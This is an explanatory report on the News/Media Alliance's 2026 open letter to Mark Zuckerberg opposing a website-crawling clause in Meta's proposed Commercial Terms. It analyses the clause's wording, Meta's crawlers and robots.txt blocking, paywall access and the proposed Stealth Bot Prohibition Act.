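# The News/Media Alliance letter to Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's pledge to consult publishers on its commercial terms

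## Who the parties are and how the dispute began

In October 2026 the News/Media Alliance ("the Alliance"), a trade association of US newspaper, magazine and digital publishers, demanded that the technology company Meta withdraw new contract terms for businesses that use its services. Meta owns Facebook, Messenger, Instagram, WhatsApp and Threads. The new terms would have authorised Meta to use automated programs to collect content from those businesses' websites. Publishers feared that Meta would take their journalism without paying and use it to build artificial intelligence (AI) products that compete with them. Meta replied that the terms served its advertising and business products and had nothing to do with collecting news. It then postponed the terms, promised to consult publishers, and on 5 November suspended the change without setting a new date. The consultation runs into 2027.

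### The News/Media Alliance

The News/Media Alliance is a nonprofit organisation based in Arlington, Virginia (Rijo, 2026, *News/Media Alliance gives Meta until Oct 26 to answer on crawling terms*). On 22 October it sent Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, the document at the centre of the dispute, *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (News/Media Alliance, 2026) ("the letter"). The Alliance opens the letter by saying that it has more than 2,000 newspaper, magazine and digital publishers as members. It says they account for nearly 90 percent of daily newspaper circulation in the United States and include more than 500 individual magazine and digital-only brands.

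Those figures, which come from the Alliance itself, support its claim to speak for most of the American newspaper business. But circulation measures copies of newspapers, while the dispute with Meta is about websites, and the members' share of online news reading could be quite different.

Danielle Coffey, the Alliance's president and chief executive, signed the letter and has been the campaign's main spokesperson. Much of the Alliance's work is lobbying, both on copyright and AI and on older print-trade concerns such as postal rates, tariffs and advertising taxes. It tracks state bills, keeps a resource centre on the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, and has published principles for AI developers and white papers on generative AI and on Google's market dominance.

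The News/Media Alliance represents publishers politically. It also runs an AI licensing programme for its members, so it has a stake in a market where AI companies pay for articles. A contract that gave one of the largest technology companies the same articles for free would damage that market.

### Meta's Commercial Terms

Meta's Commercial Terms are the contract that the company applies to anyone who uses Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp or Messenger for business. Private users accept separate terms of service. According to Kubicki (2026), in *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30*, the Commercial Terms bind a company if it runs advertisements or manages a Facebook Page, an Instagram account, a Messenger account or a WhatsApp channel. Nieman Lab, a Harvard University publication about the news industry, similarly described the new version as covering accounts that manage pages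 and groups, run advertisements, send marketing messages or use Meta's dashboard for businesses, in a passage quoted by Heer (2026) in *Meta's New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*. "Business account" below means any account of this kind.

Website operators can also come under the Commercial Terms by using Meta's software tools and plugins. Meta offers these under separate Platform Terms, which list the Commercial Terms among the other contracts that may apply to anyone using the tools.

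The version in force, dated 6 March 2024, already gives Meta a licence over some of a business's content. In the wording preserved in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, this licence extends to material that someone else makes available on the business's behalf, such as an agency that places its advertisements or a contractor that manages its Page. According to Kubicki, the 2024 version has no clause on crawling, meaning Meta's collection of material from a business's own website. The proposed version would have added one ("the crawling clause").

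The idea was less new to advertisers. Meta's Self-Serve Ad Terms, a separate contract for those who buy advertising through its online tools, have let the company crawl advertisers' domains since the version of 22 August 2025, as Kubicki also points out. Southern (2026), in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*, adds that this permission covers training and that it stayed in force when Meta suspended the new terms. A newspaper that promoted its subscriptions through Meta's self-serve advertising system in the summer of 2026 had therefore already accepted some crawling of its site. The new terms would have applied a similar permission to every business account, including the many whose holders buy no advertising. This complicates both sides' accounts, because the clause had a precedent in Meta's own contracts but was new to publishers who had never advertised with the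 company.

Like other companies, publishers use business accounts to advertise what they sell, such as subscriptions and events, and to answer messages. They also use Facebook Pages and Instagram accounts to show their articles to people who would not otherwise visit their sites. In its first report on the terms, part of which appears in Slashdot's *Meta May Use Sweeping New Commercial TOS to Avoid Millions* (2026), Nieman Lab observed that "virtually every news organization has at least one Meta business account", including Nieman Lab itself. Most publishers were therefore already on the platforms when the new terms were introduced, and leaving to avoid them would have meant giving up what Coffey called Meta's "massive audience".

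### Crawlers, robots.txt and content licensing

A crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages and copies their content, a practice also called scraping. It requests a page much as a browser does, stores the text, follows links to other pages and may return later to check for changes. Search engines depend on crawlers to build their indexes, and most publishers welcome those visits because search results send readers back to them. AI companies also use crawlers to gather text for training their models and to fetch current information when a user asks a chatbot a question. In these cases, the reader may get an article's content without opening it.

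A website can use a text file called robots.txt to list the pages that particular crawlers, or all of them, should not visit. Crawlers can read the file before they fetch anything else, but it doesn't prevent them from fetching the listed pages, so its effect depends on whether the crawler's operator chooses to comply. A publisher that wants to block access has to do so on its own servers, for instance by refusing connections from a known crawler or requiring visitors to log in.

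Content licensing is the paid alternative, in which a publisher lets another company use its articles for stated purposes, usually for a fee and a fixed period. In 2024 Meta signed a multi-year licensing agreement with the news agency Reuters, which allowed Meta's AI chatbot to use Reuters reporting to answer questions from users in the United States about current events. The companies did not disclose the price, according to *self deprecating and inconsistent* (2024), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney. The timing was odd, because Meta had been reducing the amount of news on its services. It had also abandoned earlier payment agreements with Australian publishers, which the Australian government called a "dereliction" of its commitment to the country's news media. Publishers therefore had evidence that Meta would pay for journalism when it wanted to, but would also stop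 paying.

How much a licence is worth depends partly on whether training an AI model on news articles is fair use, a US copyright doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. If it is not, developers need permission, and publishers can charge for it. News organisations are fighting OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over this question, and Heer describes the results of fair-use arguments in US courts so far as mixed.

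If every publisher with a business account has already agreed, under Meta's new terms, to the crawling and to the use of the collected material, Meta can point to that agreement even where fair use fails. Heer suspected that this was one purpose of the terms. That suspicion is an inference from their wording and timing, and Meta has given a different purpose.

### Nieman Lab's report and the first reactions

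On 15 October 2026, Andrew Deck and Hanaa' Tameez of Nieman Lab reported that Meta had posted a preview of new Commercial Terms, due to take effect on 30 October. The three legal experts they asked to read the text all thought Meta could use it to argue for a right to scrape news sites and train AI products on the results. The report started a public dispute over what might have passed as a routine contract update, and objectors had fifteen days before the terms were due to take effect.

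Other outlets had covered the story by the next day. Ars Technica, a technology site, stressed the licensing fees that publishers might lose, and Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for search marketers, compared the old and new texts side by side.

Meta disputed the reading from the start. A spokesperson told Ars Technica that "there is no change to how Meta uses web crawlers". On 16 October Andy Stone, the company's vice president of communications, wrote on X that the update was meant to give Meta accurate information about products for sale on other companies' websites, so that it could recommend advertisements and content on its own platforms. He said the update was "not about scraping news sites". The post appears in an Associated Press article that The Free Speech Center republished as *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026).

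These replies do not strictly contradict the experts' reading. Meta was describing what its crawlers did and what it meant the clause for, while the experts were describing what the clause would permit, which a company might not fully use for years. That same day, Meta removed the word "train" from the text and tied the use of scraped content to "advertising and business products". In the letter, Coffey presents the deletion as a response to publishers' objections and argues that it changed little.

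Also on 16 October, the News/Media Alliance (2026) issued its first statement on the new terms, calling them "outrageous and probably illegal". The claim of illegality was a prediction, since no court or regulator had ruled on the terms. When Rijo reviewed the dispute six days later, there was still no finding that they were anticompetitive. By then the Alliance had set out its objections in the letter and asked Meta to answer publicly by 26 October.

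### Chronology

The dates up to 5 November mostly follow the list of events in Tameez (2026), in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*.

- **15 October 2026:** Nieman Lab reported on the new terms, due to take effect on 30 October.
- **16 October:** The Alliance called the terms "outrageous and probably illegal"; Meta removed the word "train".
- **21 October:** Nieman Lab reported that British politicians and German publishers had asked regulators to have the terms paused.
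- **22 October:** The Alliance sent the letter. WAN-IFRA, an international association of news publishers, wrote to Meta the same day, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publisher groups challenge Meta scraping terms ahead of Oct. 30 deadline*.
- **23 October:** Meta moved the effective date back by three weeks, to 20 November.
- **27 October:** Nieman Lab reported that Senator Adam Schiff of California had told Meta to scrap the terms.
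- **28 October:** Stone promised "a full consultation" before any change of policy ("the pledge").
- **28 October:** A Norwegian court temporarily suspended the terms at the request of 180 media companies.
- **30 October:** The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, or CMA (2026), opened an investigation into the terms.
- **By 5 November:** A court in Brazil had also issued a preliminary injunction against the terms.
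- **5 November:** Meta announced that the new terms would not take effect on 20 November and that the existing ones remained in force ("the pause").
- **18 November:** Meta set out a consultation in three stages, with a revised draft due in early 2027 and no new effective date, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *メタ、商用利用規約の改定を保留したまま報道機関と協議 改定案は2027年初めに提示* (2026).

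## What the crawling clause would have allowed

The crawling clause was a two-sentence paragraph in Section 1 of the proposed Commercial Terms. Meta renamed that section from "Licences" to "Licences and rights you provide Meta". The clause's first sentence gave Meta permission to collect material from websites, and the second set out what Meta could do with it. *Meta's new terms let it crawl business websites to train AI* (Rijo, 2026) reprints the full paragraph from the UK English edition.

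Meta's existing licence under the 2024 version covers only the photos, videos and other protected material that a business chooses to "share, post, or upload", in the wording preserved in ConductAtlas' *IP license grant for commercial content*. A newspaper that puts a photograph on its Facebook Page gives Meta rights in that photograph, but not in the articles that stay on the newspaper's own site. The crawling clause would have extended Meta's rights to those articles.

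### Which websites the clause covered

The clause covered domains, web pages and URLs "associated with your products or services", a phrase the terms did not define. As Rijo points out, a retailer could take it to mean only the pages that show its goods, while a publisher, whose product is journalism, could take it to mean the entire site. Mean CEO's *Meta's New Business Terms Let It Crawl Your Website and Train AI*, a blog post for startup founders, reports that Stephen Beale, editor of The Steampunk Explorer, consulted a lawyer about the clause. The lawyer told him that "any content" might even include e-books, videos and music that a creator sells through Amazon or Bandcamp, though a narrower reading was also possible.

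The clause also covered pages "made available through your or users' use" of Meta's products, so posting a link to a page could bring it under the clause, whoever owned the site. Rijo notes that the terms did not explain how a business could give permission for sites it does not operate. A business normally cannot give that permission. If a customer posts a newspaper's review on a bakery's Facebook Page, for example, the bakery's contract with Meta does not bind the newspaper.

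These words could matter more to a publisher with its own business account, since it would have accepted the contract and would also own the page. The News/Media Alliance relies on them for its broadest claim about the clause, that the licence "appears to reach every article on a publisher's website or that a reader shares". The first half of that claim depends on treating a whole news site as "associated with" the publisher's product. That is a natural reading, though a court could choose a narrower one.

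### Collection, test credentials and repeat visits

The clause would have let Meta "access, index, cache, analyse, collect, retrieve or crawl" content on the covered sites. Indexing pages means building a searchable record of them, and caching them means storing copies. Meta could have done any of this itself or through "any entity acting on our behalf", which would include a contractor.

Meta could also "periodically pull updates". This makes sense for an online shop, whose advertisements need to show current prices and stock. On a news site, however, the updates are new articles, so regular visits would give Meta the newspaper's work as it was published. The clause set no limit on how often Meta could visit, how many pages it could copy or how long it could keep them.

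The permission to "create test credentials" is harder to explain. Heaton (2026), in *Your Facebook page now comes with a licence to your website*, took it to mean that Meta's crawlers might create accounts on businesses' sites. James Grimmelmann, who teaches internet law at Cornell, told Nieman Lab that the wording would technically let Meta "sign up as a fake user" and read what a publisher keeps behind a registration wall. The permission also has a plausible retail use, since some shops show prices only to logged-in customers and an automated visitor would need an account to check them. But the clause did not restrict test credentials to shops, and Meta declined to tell Nieman Lab whether it would use them to get past paywalls.

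### Permitted uses and the mid-October edit

The original wording let Meta use the collected content for its "Meta Company Products", a defined term covering all its apps, sites and services, including to develop, improve and train those products. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes Commercial Terms Language Experts Said Allowed Scraping of News Sites* (2026), which summarises the press coverage, Nieman Lab found that Meta's terms of service list "AI at Meta" among the company's products. In the letter, Coffey gives further examples: the Meta AI assistant, the Muse AI agent, and a set of tools called Business Agents that the new terms incorporated by reference. On this reading, Meta could have trained its consumer chatbot on a newspaper's articles.

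The end of the sentence left some room for a narrower reading. After Meta Company Products, it listed "services and features provided under these Commercial Terms and any other applicable supplemental terms". If "provided under these Commercial Terms" qualified the whole list, the permission mainly covered what Meta supplies to businesses, but if it qualified only "services and features", the permission covered everything Meta makes. The grammar allows both readings, and Meta's later statement that the crawling terms "only applied to our ads and business products" fits the narrower one.

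Meta then changed the sentence, though sources differ on the day. Tameez dates the edit to 16 October. Nieman Lab's report of the following day, quoted in *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again* (Heer, 2026), gives the same date, "Friday afternoon". Bot Mutiny, relying on the technology news site The Verge, gives Saturday 17 October. The earlier date has better support because it comes from the reporters who were following the text. Some later articles are out of date. Heaton, for example, was still describing the original wording on 19 October.

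The table compares the two wordings. The revised wording is the version Coffey quotes in the letter.

| Part of the clause | Original wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | Sites "associated with your products or services", or made available through "your or users' use" of Meta's products | The same |
| Means of collection | Automated software and "test credentials" | The same |
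| Repeat visits | Meta may "periodically pull updates" | The same |
| Permitted uses | "provide, develop, improve, research, train and maintain the integrity of" | "develop, improve, research, and maintain" |
| Products the content may serve | Meta Company Products, with services and features under the Commercial Terms and supplemental terms | "advertising and business products" |

The edit therefore changed how Meta could use the content, but not what it could collect or how. Bot Mutiny could not tell from the first press reports whether the permission for scrapers and test credentials had survived. Coffey was still quoting that permission on 22 October, so it had.

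Of the two changes, the limit to "advertising and business products" probably mattered more. Removing "train" while leaving "develop" accomplished little, because developing an AI product ordinarily includes training it. The new limit excluded at least some uses, such as a general chatbot for consumers, which is not an advertising or business product in ordinary language. But the revised terms did not define the phrase, as the Alliance complains, and Grimmelmann called the permission to develop such products "still broad enough to drive a truck through". Meta sells advertisers AI tools that help make advertisements, and Business Agents seems from its name to be a business product. Meta could have argued that the terms allowed it to train both on news articles.

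A publisher could have countered that Meta deleted "train" after a public objection to that word, and that courts often interpret unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them. The edit strengthened publishers' case against AI training but did not expressly ban it.

The letter also quotes a permission to "provide, develop, improve, research, and maintain Meta Company Products", which is not limited to advertising. This appears to come from a different sentence in Section 1. Rijo quotes a new sentence that has the same list of verbs and applies to "such Content", apparently the content a business shares on Meta's services. If so, the broad permission that remained after the edit was for posts and uploads, and the letter blurs the difference between these and articles Meta would have crawled.

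### Acceptance and indemnity

Under Section 7, a business would have accepted these terms by continuing to use Meta's products. A business that objected would have had to "stop all access or use of our Products for business or commercial purposes". Heaton notes that there would be no box to tick. According to Mean CEO, the new terms let businesses opt out only of the arbitration clause, which concerns how the parties settle disputes. The letter also raises the separate legal question of whether such silence amounts to valid consent.

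Meta's definition of business use applied "regardless of the entity type", in the words Heaton quotes, so the terms would have covered a nonprofit newsroom with a Facebook Page as well as a commercial newspaper group. Meta gave notice of the change in Meta Business Suite, its dashboard for businesses, where Beale saw the announcement on 2 October. Beale compared the old and new terms in Microsoft Word and published the crawling clause on 14 October, a day before Nieman Lab's report. Account holders who did not compare the terms could easily have missed the clause.

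A footnote in the letter describes, but does not quote, a further burden on publishers in Section 6a. According to the letter, publishers would have had to indemnify Meta, or cover its losses, if a third party brought a claim over the use of the publishers' content on Meta's products. Coffey calls the accompanying promise about rights an "impossible warranty".

The objection makes sense because a newspaper may publish agency stories, freelance photographs, syndicated columns and readers' comments, and it often has permission only to publish them. The 2024 terms require a business to secure the rights Meta needs to "display, distribute and deliver" what it posts. Rijo found that the new version added the right to "create derivative works", meaning new works made from the original. A photographer may never have granted the newspaper that right. If Meta used the photograph in a product and the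 photographer sued, the newspaper might have had to pay. The letter does not reproduce the wording needed to tell whether Section 6a went as far as the letter claims for crawled material, as well as for material the newspaper had posted itself.

### A local newspaper with a Facebook Page

Suppose a local newspaper has a Facebook Page and buys no advertisements. It publishes its articles on its own website, some behind a free registration form. A reader shares a link to an article about a council vote.

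Under the current terms, the newspaper has licensed to Meta what it posts on its Page but has not agreed to any use of the content on its website. Meta already visits the shared article to show a preview of the link on Facebook. It describes the main purpose of the crawler involved, FacebookExternalHit, as crawling the content of sites that people share on its apps. If the reader pastes a paragraph of the article into a public post, Meta may also be able to use that paragraph for training, since public posts by ordinary users can already go into its AI models, according to the Associated Press report on The Free Speech Center's site.

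Under the original wording, the newspaper would have authorised Meta, just by keeping its Page, to copy the article and, on the natural reading, the rest of the site. Meta could have created an account to read the articles behind the registration form, come back for the next week's reporting, and used all of it to train AI products. On the broader reading, those products included the Meta AI assistant, which could then have answered a local resident's question about the council without sending the resident to the newspaper.

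The reader's link would have mattered mainly if a court interpreted the clause narrowly. A court might have decided, for example, that the newspaper's "products" were its subscriptions, so only the subscription page was associated with them. The article on the council vote would still have been covered because a user had shared it on Facebook, but an old article that nobody had shared would not have been.

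Under the revised wording, Meta could have collected the same material. It could have used the council article to improve its advertising system, for instance by working out what readers of such articles are interested in, or to develop a tool that writes advertisements for businesses. It would have had a much weaker claim to use the article to develop its consumer chatbot. But if Meta had trained a language model on the article to write advertisements and later used the same model in its chatbot, the newspaper would have had to argue that the permission didn't cover the second use, which it might never have learned about.

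### How the experts and Meta read the clause

Nieman Lab's three experts based their first opinions on the original wording. Grimmelmann, the firmest of the three, thought the clause clearly gave Meta permission to train AI on any content from publishers' sites, and possibly to make some of it available in competition with them. Matt Topic, a media and intellectual property lawyer at Loevy & Loevy, called it "a remarkable provision to bury" in terms of service. He was unsure whether a court would enforce it but advised publishers to assume that one would. Benjamin Sobel, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, focused on how Meta tied its business products to the crawling permission. Bot Mutiny adds that, in the experts' view, any AI training on the content would still depend on unsettled fair use questions.

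In a summary that Heer quotes, Nieman Lab wrote only that the terms "could be used to argue" for such a right. The wording of the terms supports this claim about a future legal argument. Predicting that Meta would build a news product from the articles would require evidence of the company's plans, which none of the three claimed to have.

Maria Pallante, president of the Association of American Publishers, argued that by asking for consent Meta was "implicitly acknowledging that permission is required" to use creative works to develop its products. That goes too far. Companies often ask for permission they believe they do not need, because a signed contract is cheaper to rely on than a disputed legal defence. Still, the clause suggests that Meta thought the permission was worth having.

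Parts of the clause fit the explanation in Stone's post of 16 October, that Meta wanted accurate product information for its advertisements and recommendations. The phrase "associated with your products or services" seems written with shops in mind, and an advertising system needs to revisit pages to keep prices correct.

Meta could have limited the clause to product names, prices, pictures and availability, or excluded news sites. Instead, the permission covered "any content". Even after the edit, which Meta presented as a clarification, a publisher would have had to rely on Stone's post for assurance that Meta would leave its articles alone.

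Meta also said its crawling would not change. Stone and another spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called any suggestion to the contrary "false". Kubicki notes that Meta's documentation already lists a crawler, Meta-ExternalAgent, that collects content for AI training. Meta may well keep running it as before, but it would still gain from the clause, which would give it publishers' contractual permission to copy their articles.

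### The older advertising terms

In Meta's first reply to Nieman Lab, a spokesperson said that language about crawling had been scattered across several contracts, including the terms for generative AI in advertisements, and that the update merely brought it together. Beale had received a similar answer and asked Meta to show where the language already existed. According to Mean CEO, Beale was still waiting for proof after three emails.

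Some of the language already existed in Meta's advertising terms. The Ad Creative Generative AI Terms of 2024 let Meta crawl the web addresses that advertisers supply with their ads. Mean CEO points out that this permission covers use only "in connection with your ads" and does not mention training. Southern reports that the Self-Serve Ad Terms of August 2025 also permit training. Southern's earlier article, *Meta's New Terms Expand Crawling Rights Beyond Advertisers* (2026), described the proposed terms as widening rights that ad buyers had already granted.

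These four contracts bind different groups of businesses. The existing versions all remain in force because Meta paused the updates in its notice of 5 November, which Tameez quotes.

| Contract | Who accepts it | What it lets Meta crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial Terms, March 2024 | Everyone who uses Meta's services for business | No permission to crawl |
| Product Catalog Terms | Businesses that use Meta's product catalogues | No permission to crawl |
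| Ad Creative Generative AI Terms, 2024 | Advertisers that use Meta's AI tools to make advertisements | Addresses supplied with the advertisements, for use with those advertisements |
| Self-Serve Ad Terms, August 2025 | Businesses that buy advertisements through Meta's online tools | The advertiser's domains and URLs, including for training |
| Proposed Commercial Terms (paused) | Everyone who uses Meta's services for business | Sites associated with the business's products or services, or made available through its own or users' use of Meta's products |

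Meta's own description of the reorganisation makes its account less convincing. In the announcement that Beale quoted, Meta planned to merge the Product Catalog Terms, which, as Beale observed, do not mention crawling, into the Commercial Terms. The Ad Creative Generative AI Terms, which contained the permission for generative AI in advertisements, would go into the Self-Serve Ad Terms, a contract for advertisers. Combining these overlapping documents does not explain why a crawling clause should appear in the Commercial Terms, which bind everyone else.

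Meta's claim of continuity is partly right for businesses that already buy advertisements through its online tools, because they have already accepted the 2025 terms. But Kubicki reports that the proposed advertising terms would have given Meta the same wider permission as the new Commercial Terms, so advertisers would also have granted more than before.

The claim describes the contract incorrectly for the local newspaper in the example. The newspaper has never bought an advertisement, so it has never accepted the advertising terms, and the new clause would have been its first agreement to let Meta crawl its website. Because Meta paused the change, the newspaper still hasn't agreed to crawling. But if it paid to promote a single article through the self-serve system, it would accept the 2025 terms. Those already permit training, the use that Meta deleted from its new draft in October.

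## Whether publishers could block Meta's crawlers

When publishers objected to the crawling clause, Meta answered that they could still block its crawlers with robots.txt. The News/Media Alliance replied in the letter that this was "not a practical option". Meta had not promised in the new terms to follow robots.txt or to use only crawlers that identify themselves. The Alliance also argued that publishers must generally allow Meta's advertising crawler for their own advertisements to work, and that the terms did not limit how Meta could use the content this crawler collected.

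Judging by Meta's documentation, publishers could have blocked most of its known crawlers. But blocking some of them would have lost publishers readers or possibly advertising, and Meta had no contractual duty to respect any of the blocks.

### How a robots.txt rule works

A program that requests a web page normally sends a short text, called a user-agent string, that gives its name. Each rule in robots.txt begins with one of these names. The following two lines ask Meta's AI training crawler to stay off an entire site:

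```
User-agent: meta-externalagent
Disallow: /
```

The slash in the second line stands for every page on the site. A newspaper that wanted to protect only its archive could put a path such as /archive/ there instead. The rule applies only to the crawler it names, so a publisher has to write one for each crawler it wants to exclude. It can also replace the name with an asterisk to cover all crawlers, but that excludes search engines too, unless the publisher adds rules to admit them.

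Meta asks site owners to allow up to 24 hours for a change to robots.txt to take effect, because its crawlers may keep an old copy of the file for that long. On a news site, the crawlers could collect another day's articles in the meantime. The change also does not affect pages that Meta has already copied.

### Meta's documented crawlers

Meta lists five crawlers in its developer documentation, which it last updated in May 2026, five months before the dispute. It calls them its "most common" crawlers, so it may have others.

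| Crawler | Purpose, according to Meta | Does Meta say it follows robots.txt? |
|---|---|---|
| FacebookExternalHit | Collects the title, description and thumbnail image of pages that people share on Meta's apps | Yes, except during security or integrity checks, such as checks for malware |
| Meta-WebIndexer | Improves search results in the Meta AI assistant | Yes |
| Meta-ExternalAds | Improves advertising and other business products and services | Yes |
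| Meta-ExternalAgent | Gathers content to train foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) or to improve products by indexing content | Yes |
| Meta-ExternalFetcher | Fetches individual links at a user's request, and helps Meta evaluate and improve AI agents | It may bypass the file |

Meta justifies the exception for Meta-ExternalFetcher by saying that a user has asked for the page, much as a reader does by typing an address into a browser. But Meta also uses this crawler to evaluate and improve its AI agents, so the exception covers some product development.

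Meta-ExternalAgent has no such exception. PPC Land, the marketing news site that Rijo founded, compares it to OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, which also collect pages in bulk and which site owners expect to follow robots.txt. The crawler appeared in July 2024. Meta updated its documentation late that month, but few people noticed until Fortune reported the change on 20 August. Publishers that block crawlers by name need to know the name first, and most publishers had probably not heard of this one before then.

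### What a publisher would lose by blocking each crawler

Of Meta's crawlers, Meta-ExternalAgent is the one a local newspaper with a Facebook Page would lose the least by blocking, because Meta mentions no benefit to the sites this crawler visits. Mean CEO advises businesses to block it and reports that 19 percent of top websites do.

If the newspaper blocked Meta-WebIndexer, it could lose some visits from links in Meta AI's answers. Meta says that allowing the crawler "helps us cite and link to your content" in those answers, but it doesn't say how many visits the links bring. The loss might be small, since a reader who has the answer may not need the article.

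FacebookExternalHit matters more to a newspaper that uses Facebook to find readers. If the newspaper blocked it, a reader who shared the article about the council vote might post a bare link, without the usual headline and picture, and fewer people would probably open it. Dark Visitors, a service that tracks crawlers, says 6 percent of top websites block FacebookExternalHit, about a third of Mean CEO's figure for the training crawler. The two samples may differ, but the gap makes sense if site owners value link previews.

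A robots.txt rule may not stop Meta-ExternalFetcher. To be sure of blocking it, a newspaper would have to refuse its requests on the server. Meta's AI tools could then no longer open the newspaper's articles for users who asked for them, some of whom may be subscribers.

The effect of blocking Meta-ExternalAds is less clear. The Alliance gives no source for its claim that advertising depends on this crawler, and Meta does not explain in its documentation what happens to a site's advertisements without it. The claim is plausible, and Alliance members that advertise with Meta may know from experience that it is true. Meta said it wanted the clause so that it could keep product information accurate, which would be difficult on pages it could not read. But the Alliance does not specify whether blocking the crawler would make this information less accurate or, more seriously, stop advertisements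 from running.

A newspaper that buys no advertisements may lose nothing by blocking this crawler. The Alliance's broader complaint, that blocking Meta's crawlers would harm publishers' "ability to promote content", is better supported for FacebookExternalHit, because Meta says Facebook cannot display a page that FacebookExternalHit cannot fetch.

### What the terms left open

The Alliance is right that Meta made no promise about robots.txt in the clause, since the paragraph that Rijo reprints does not mention the file. The clause also covered contractors, so a contractor's crawler under a different name could have visited the site of a publisher that had blocked all five crawler names in Meta's documentation.

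Nieman Lab went further in its report of 17 October, which Heer quotes. Citing legal experts, it wrote that the revised terms were "potentially superseding robots.txt files". The argument is presumably that a robots.txt rule is only a request, while the contract records the publisher's agreement to the crawling. If the local newspaper sued over pages it had asked crawlers not to visit, the outcome would be uncertain. Meta could point to the contract. The newspaper could reply that Meta had publicly told publishers to use robots.txt, and that the newspaper's robots.txt rule was better evidence of what it had agreed to than a general clause in Meta's standard terms.

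The clause authorised Meta to crawl but did not oblige a business to let the crawlers in, so a publisher could have blocked them on its own server without breaching the clause. It could have identified them by name or, more securely, by IP address. This would have stopped Meta's known crawlers, but not an unfamiliar one run by a contractor.

Meta gave a further assurance about robots.txt in November. When the Alliance wrote its letter, publishers could rely only on Meta's public statements and documentation, which the company could change without their agreement.

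Robots.txt also does not control what a company does with a page after collecting it. A publisher that blocks Meta-ExternalAgent to avoid AI training, but admits Meta-ExternalAds for its advertisements, relies on Meta to keep what the advertising crawler collects out of AI training. The crawling clause did not require Meta to do so, because it permitted the same uses of all the content Meta collected, whichever crawler fetched it.

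The Alliance slightly overstates this point when it says that the terms "do not limit" how Meta may use content from the advertising crawler. The revised wording limited that use to "advertising and business products", though these could include AI tools for advertisers.

Under the 2025 terms, publishers that buy advertisements through Meta's self-serve system already have to decide whether to admit the advertising crawler, even if they follow Mean CEO's advice and block Meta-ExternalAgent.

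### Registration walls, paywalls and test credentials

Many publishers also protect their articles with a login. A registration wall requires readers to open a free account, usually with an email address. A paywall requires a subscription, often after a few free articles. Some sites keep the text on the server until the reader logs in. Others send the whole article to every browser and cover it with a subscription notice, and a crawler that ignores the notice can copy the text without an account.

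Test credentials would have mattered on sites that withhold the text until a visitor logs in. Developers normally use these credentials to check that a system works, and the site's owner often supplies them. Under the clause, Meta could have created its own. A registration wall would hardly have slowed Meta, since anyone with an email address can open an account. At a paywall, Meta would also have needed to buy a subscription, use a free trial or ask the publisher for access, and the clause mentioned none of these.

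Meta would not tell Nieman Lab whether it would bypass paywalls this way, and its documentation does not mention logins for any of the five crawlers, so how Meta would have used the permission is unknown. The Alliance offers no evidence that Meta has ever logged in to a news site to collect articles.

Still, the permission could have weakened a publisher's legal position. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prohibits access to computers "without authorization", and US courts have applied it more readily to pages behind a login than to pages open to everyone. A publisher that had accepted the clause would have found it harder to argue that Meta's account was unauthorised, even if the publisher's terms of use banned automated collection.

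### Checking whether crawlers comply

The Alliance does not accuse Meta of ignoring robots.txt, and neither the letter nor the company's documentation gives figures on how often Meta's crawlers obey the file. The shares of websites that block these crawlers show only how many sites have rules telling them to stay away. Mean CEO also reports that Meta's crawler accounted for 7.5 percent of AI and search crawler traffic in July 2025, but that traffic could include many visits to sites that allow the crawler.

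A publisher can test compliance on its own site. Its server log records the time, page, user-agent string and IP address of each request. The publisher adds a rule, waits the 24 hours Meta asks for, and then counts the requests Meta's crawlers still make for pages the rule disallows. It also has to check that the IP addresses belong to Meta, because any program can use a Meta crawler's user-agent string.

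This test misses crawlers that hide their identity. Brown (2026), in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*, cites reporting by Digiday, a media trade publication, that some crawlers send the user-agent string of an ordinary browser and use IP addresses from home internet connections, so they look like human readers in a server log. A compliance rate that counts only crawlers that identify themselves will therefore tend to overstate the industry's compliance.

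### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

When Meta's terms became public, the Alliance was already promoting a bill on hidden crawlers, the *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Representatives Laurel Lee, Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis had introduced it in July 2026. At the end of September, the Alliance brought more than 300 publishers to Washington to lobby for the bill, according to *More than 300 publishers press Congress on stealth bot bill* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

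The bill defines a stealth bot as one that visits a site without first disclosing its identity and purpose. When a bot requests access, its operator would have to provide an accurate user-agent string and disclose the bot's "specific nature and purpose", including any plan to use the content for AI training. This information would have to be in a format the site's operator can read.

The bill would ban only some undisclosed bots, as Brown points out. It would prohibit using a stealth bot in a way that is reasonably likely to "damage, impair, or burden" a site's technical or commercial operation. It would also prohibit intentionally disguising a bot as a human user for use with generative AI, even without such harm. The Federal Trade Commission could seek penalties of up to $53,000 for each violation. State attorneys general could also sue, but the bill gives publishers no right to do so.

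Meta's documented crawlers already identify themselves, and their user-agent strings point to pages where Meta describes them, but those descriptions might not be specific enough. For example, Meta says that Meta-ExternalAds serves "use cases such as" improving advertising, which does not rule out other uses. The bill also covers anyone who directs a stealth bot or causes someone else to deploy it, so Meta could be liable for a contractor's crawler. If Meta used test credentials to pose as a reader and collect articles for a generative AI product, the ban on disguised bots could apply.

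But the bill would not require crawlers to follow robots.txt. The Alliance's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center* fairly describes the bill as giving publishers "the tools to block bad bots". Publishers would know which bots were visiting and why, but they would still have to block the unwanted ones themselves.

New York's legislature passed a narrower bill in June that covers only crawlers that visit news sites. It was still awaiting the governor's signature in mid-October, according to Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026) in *Web Scraping Digest*. The bill would let news organisations subpoena internet and other service providers to identify a hidden crawler without first suing. The lawyers doubt that a user-agent string can hold all the information the bill requires, and the federal bill could have the same problem.

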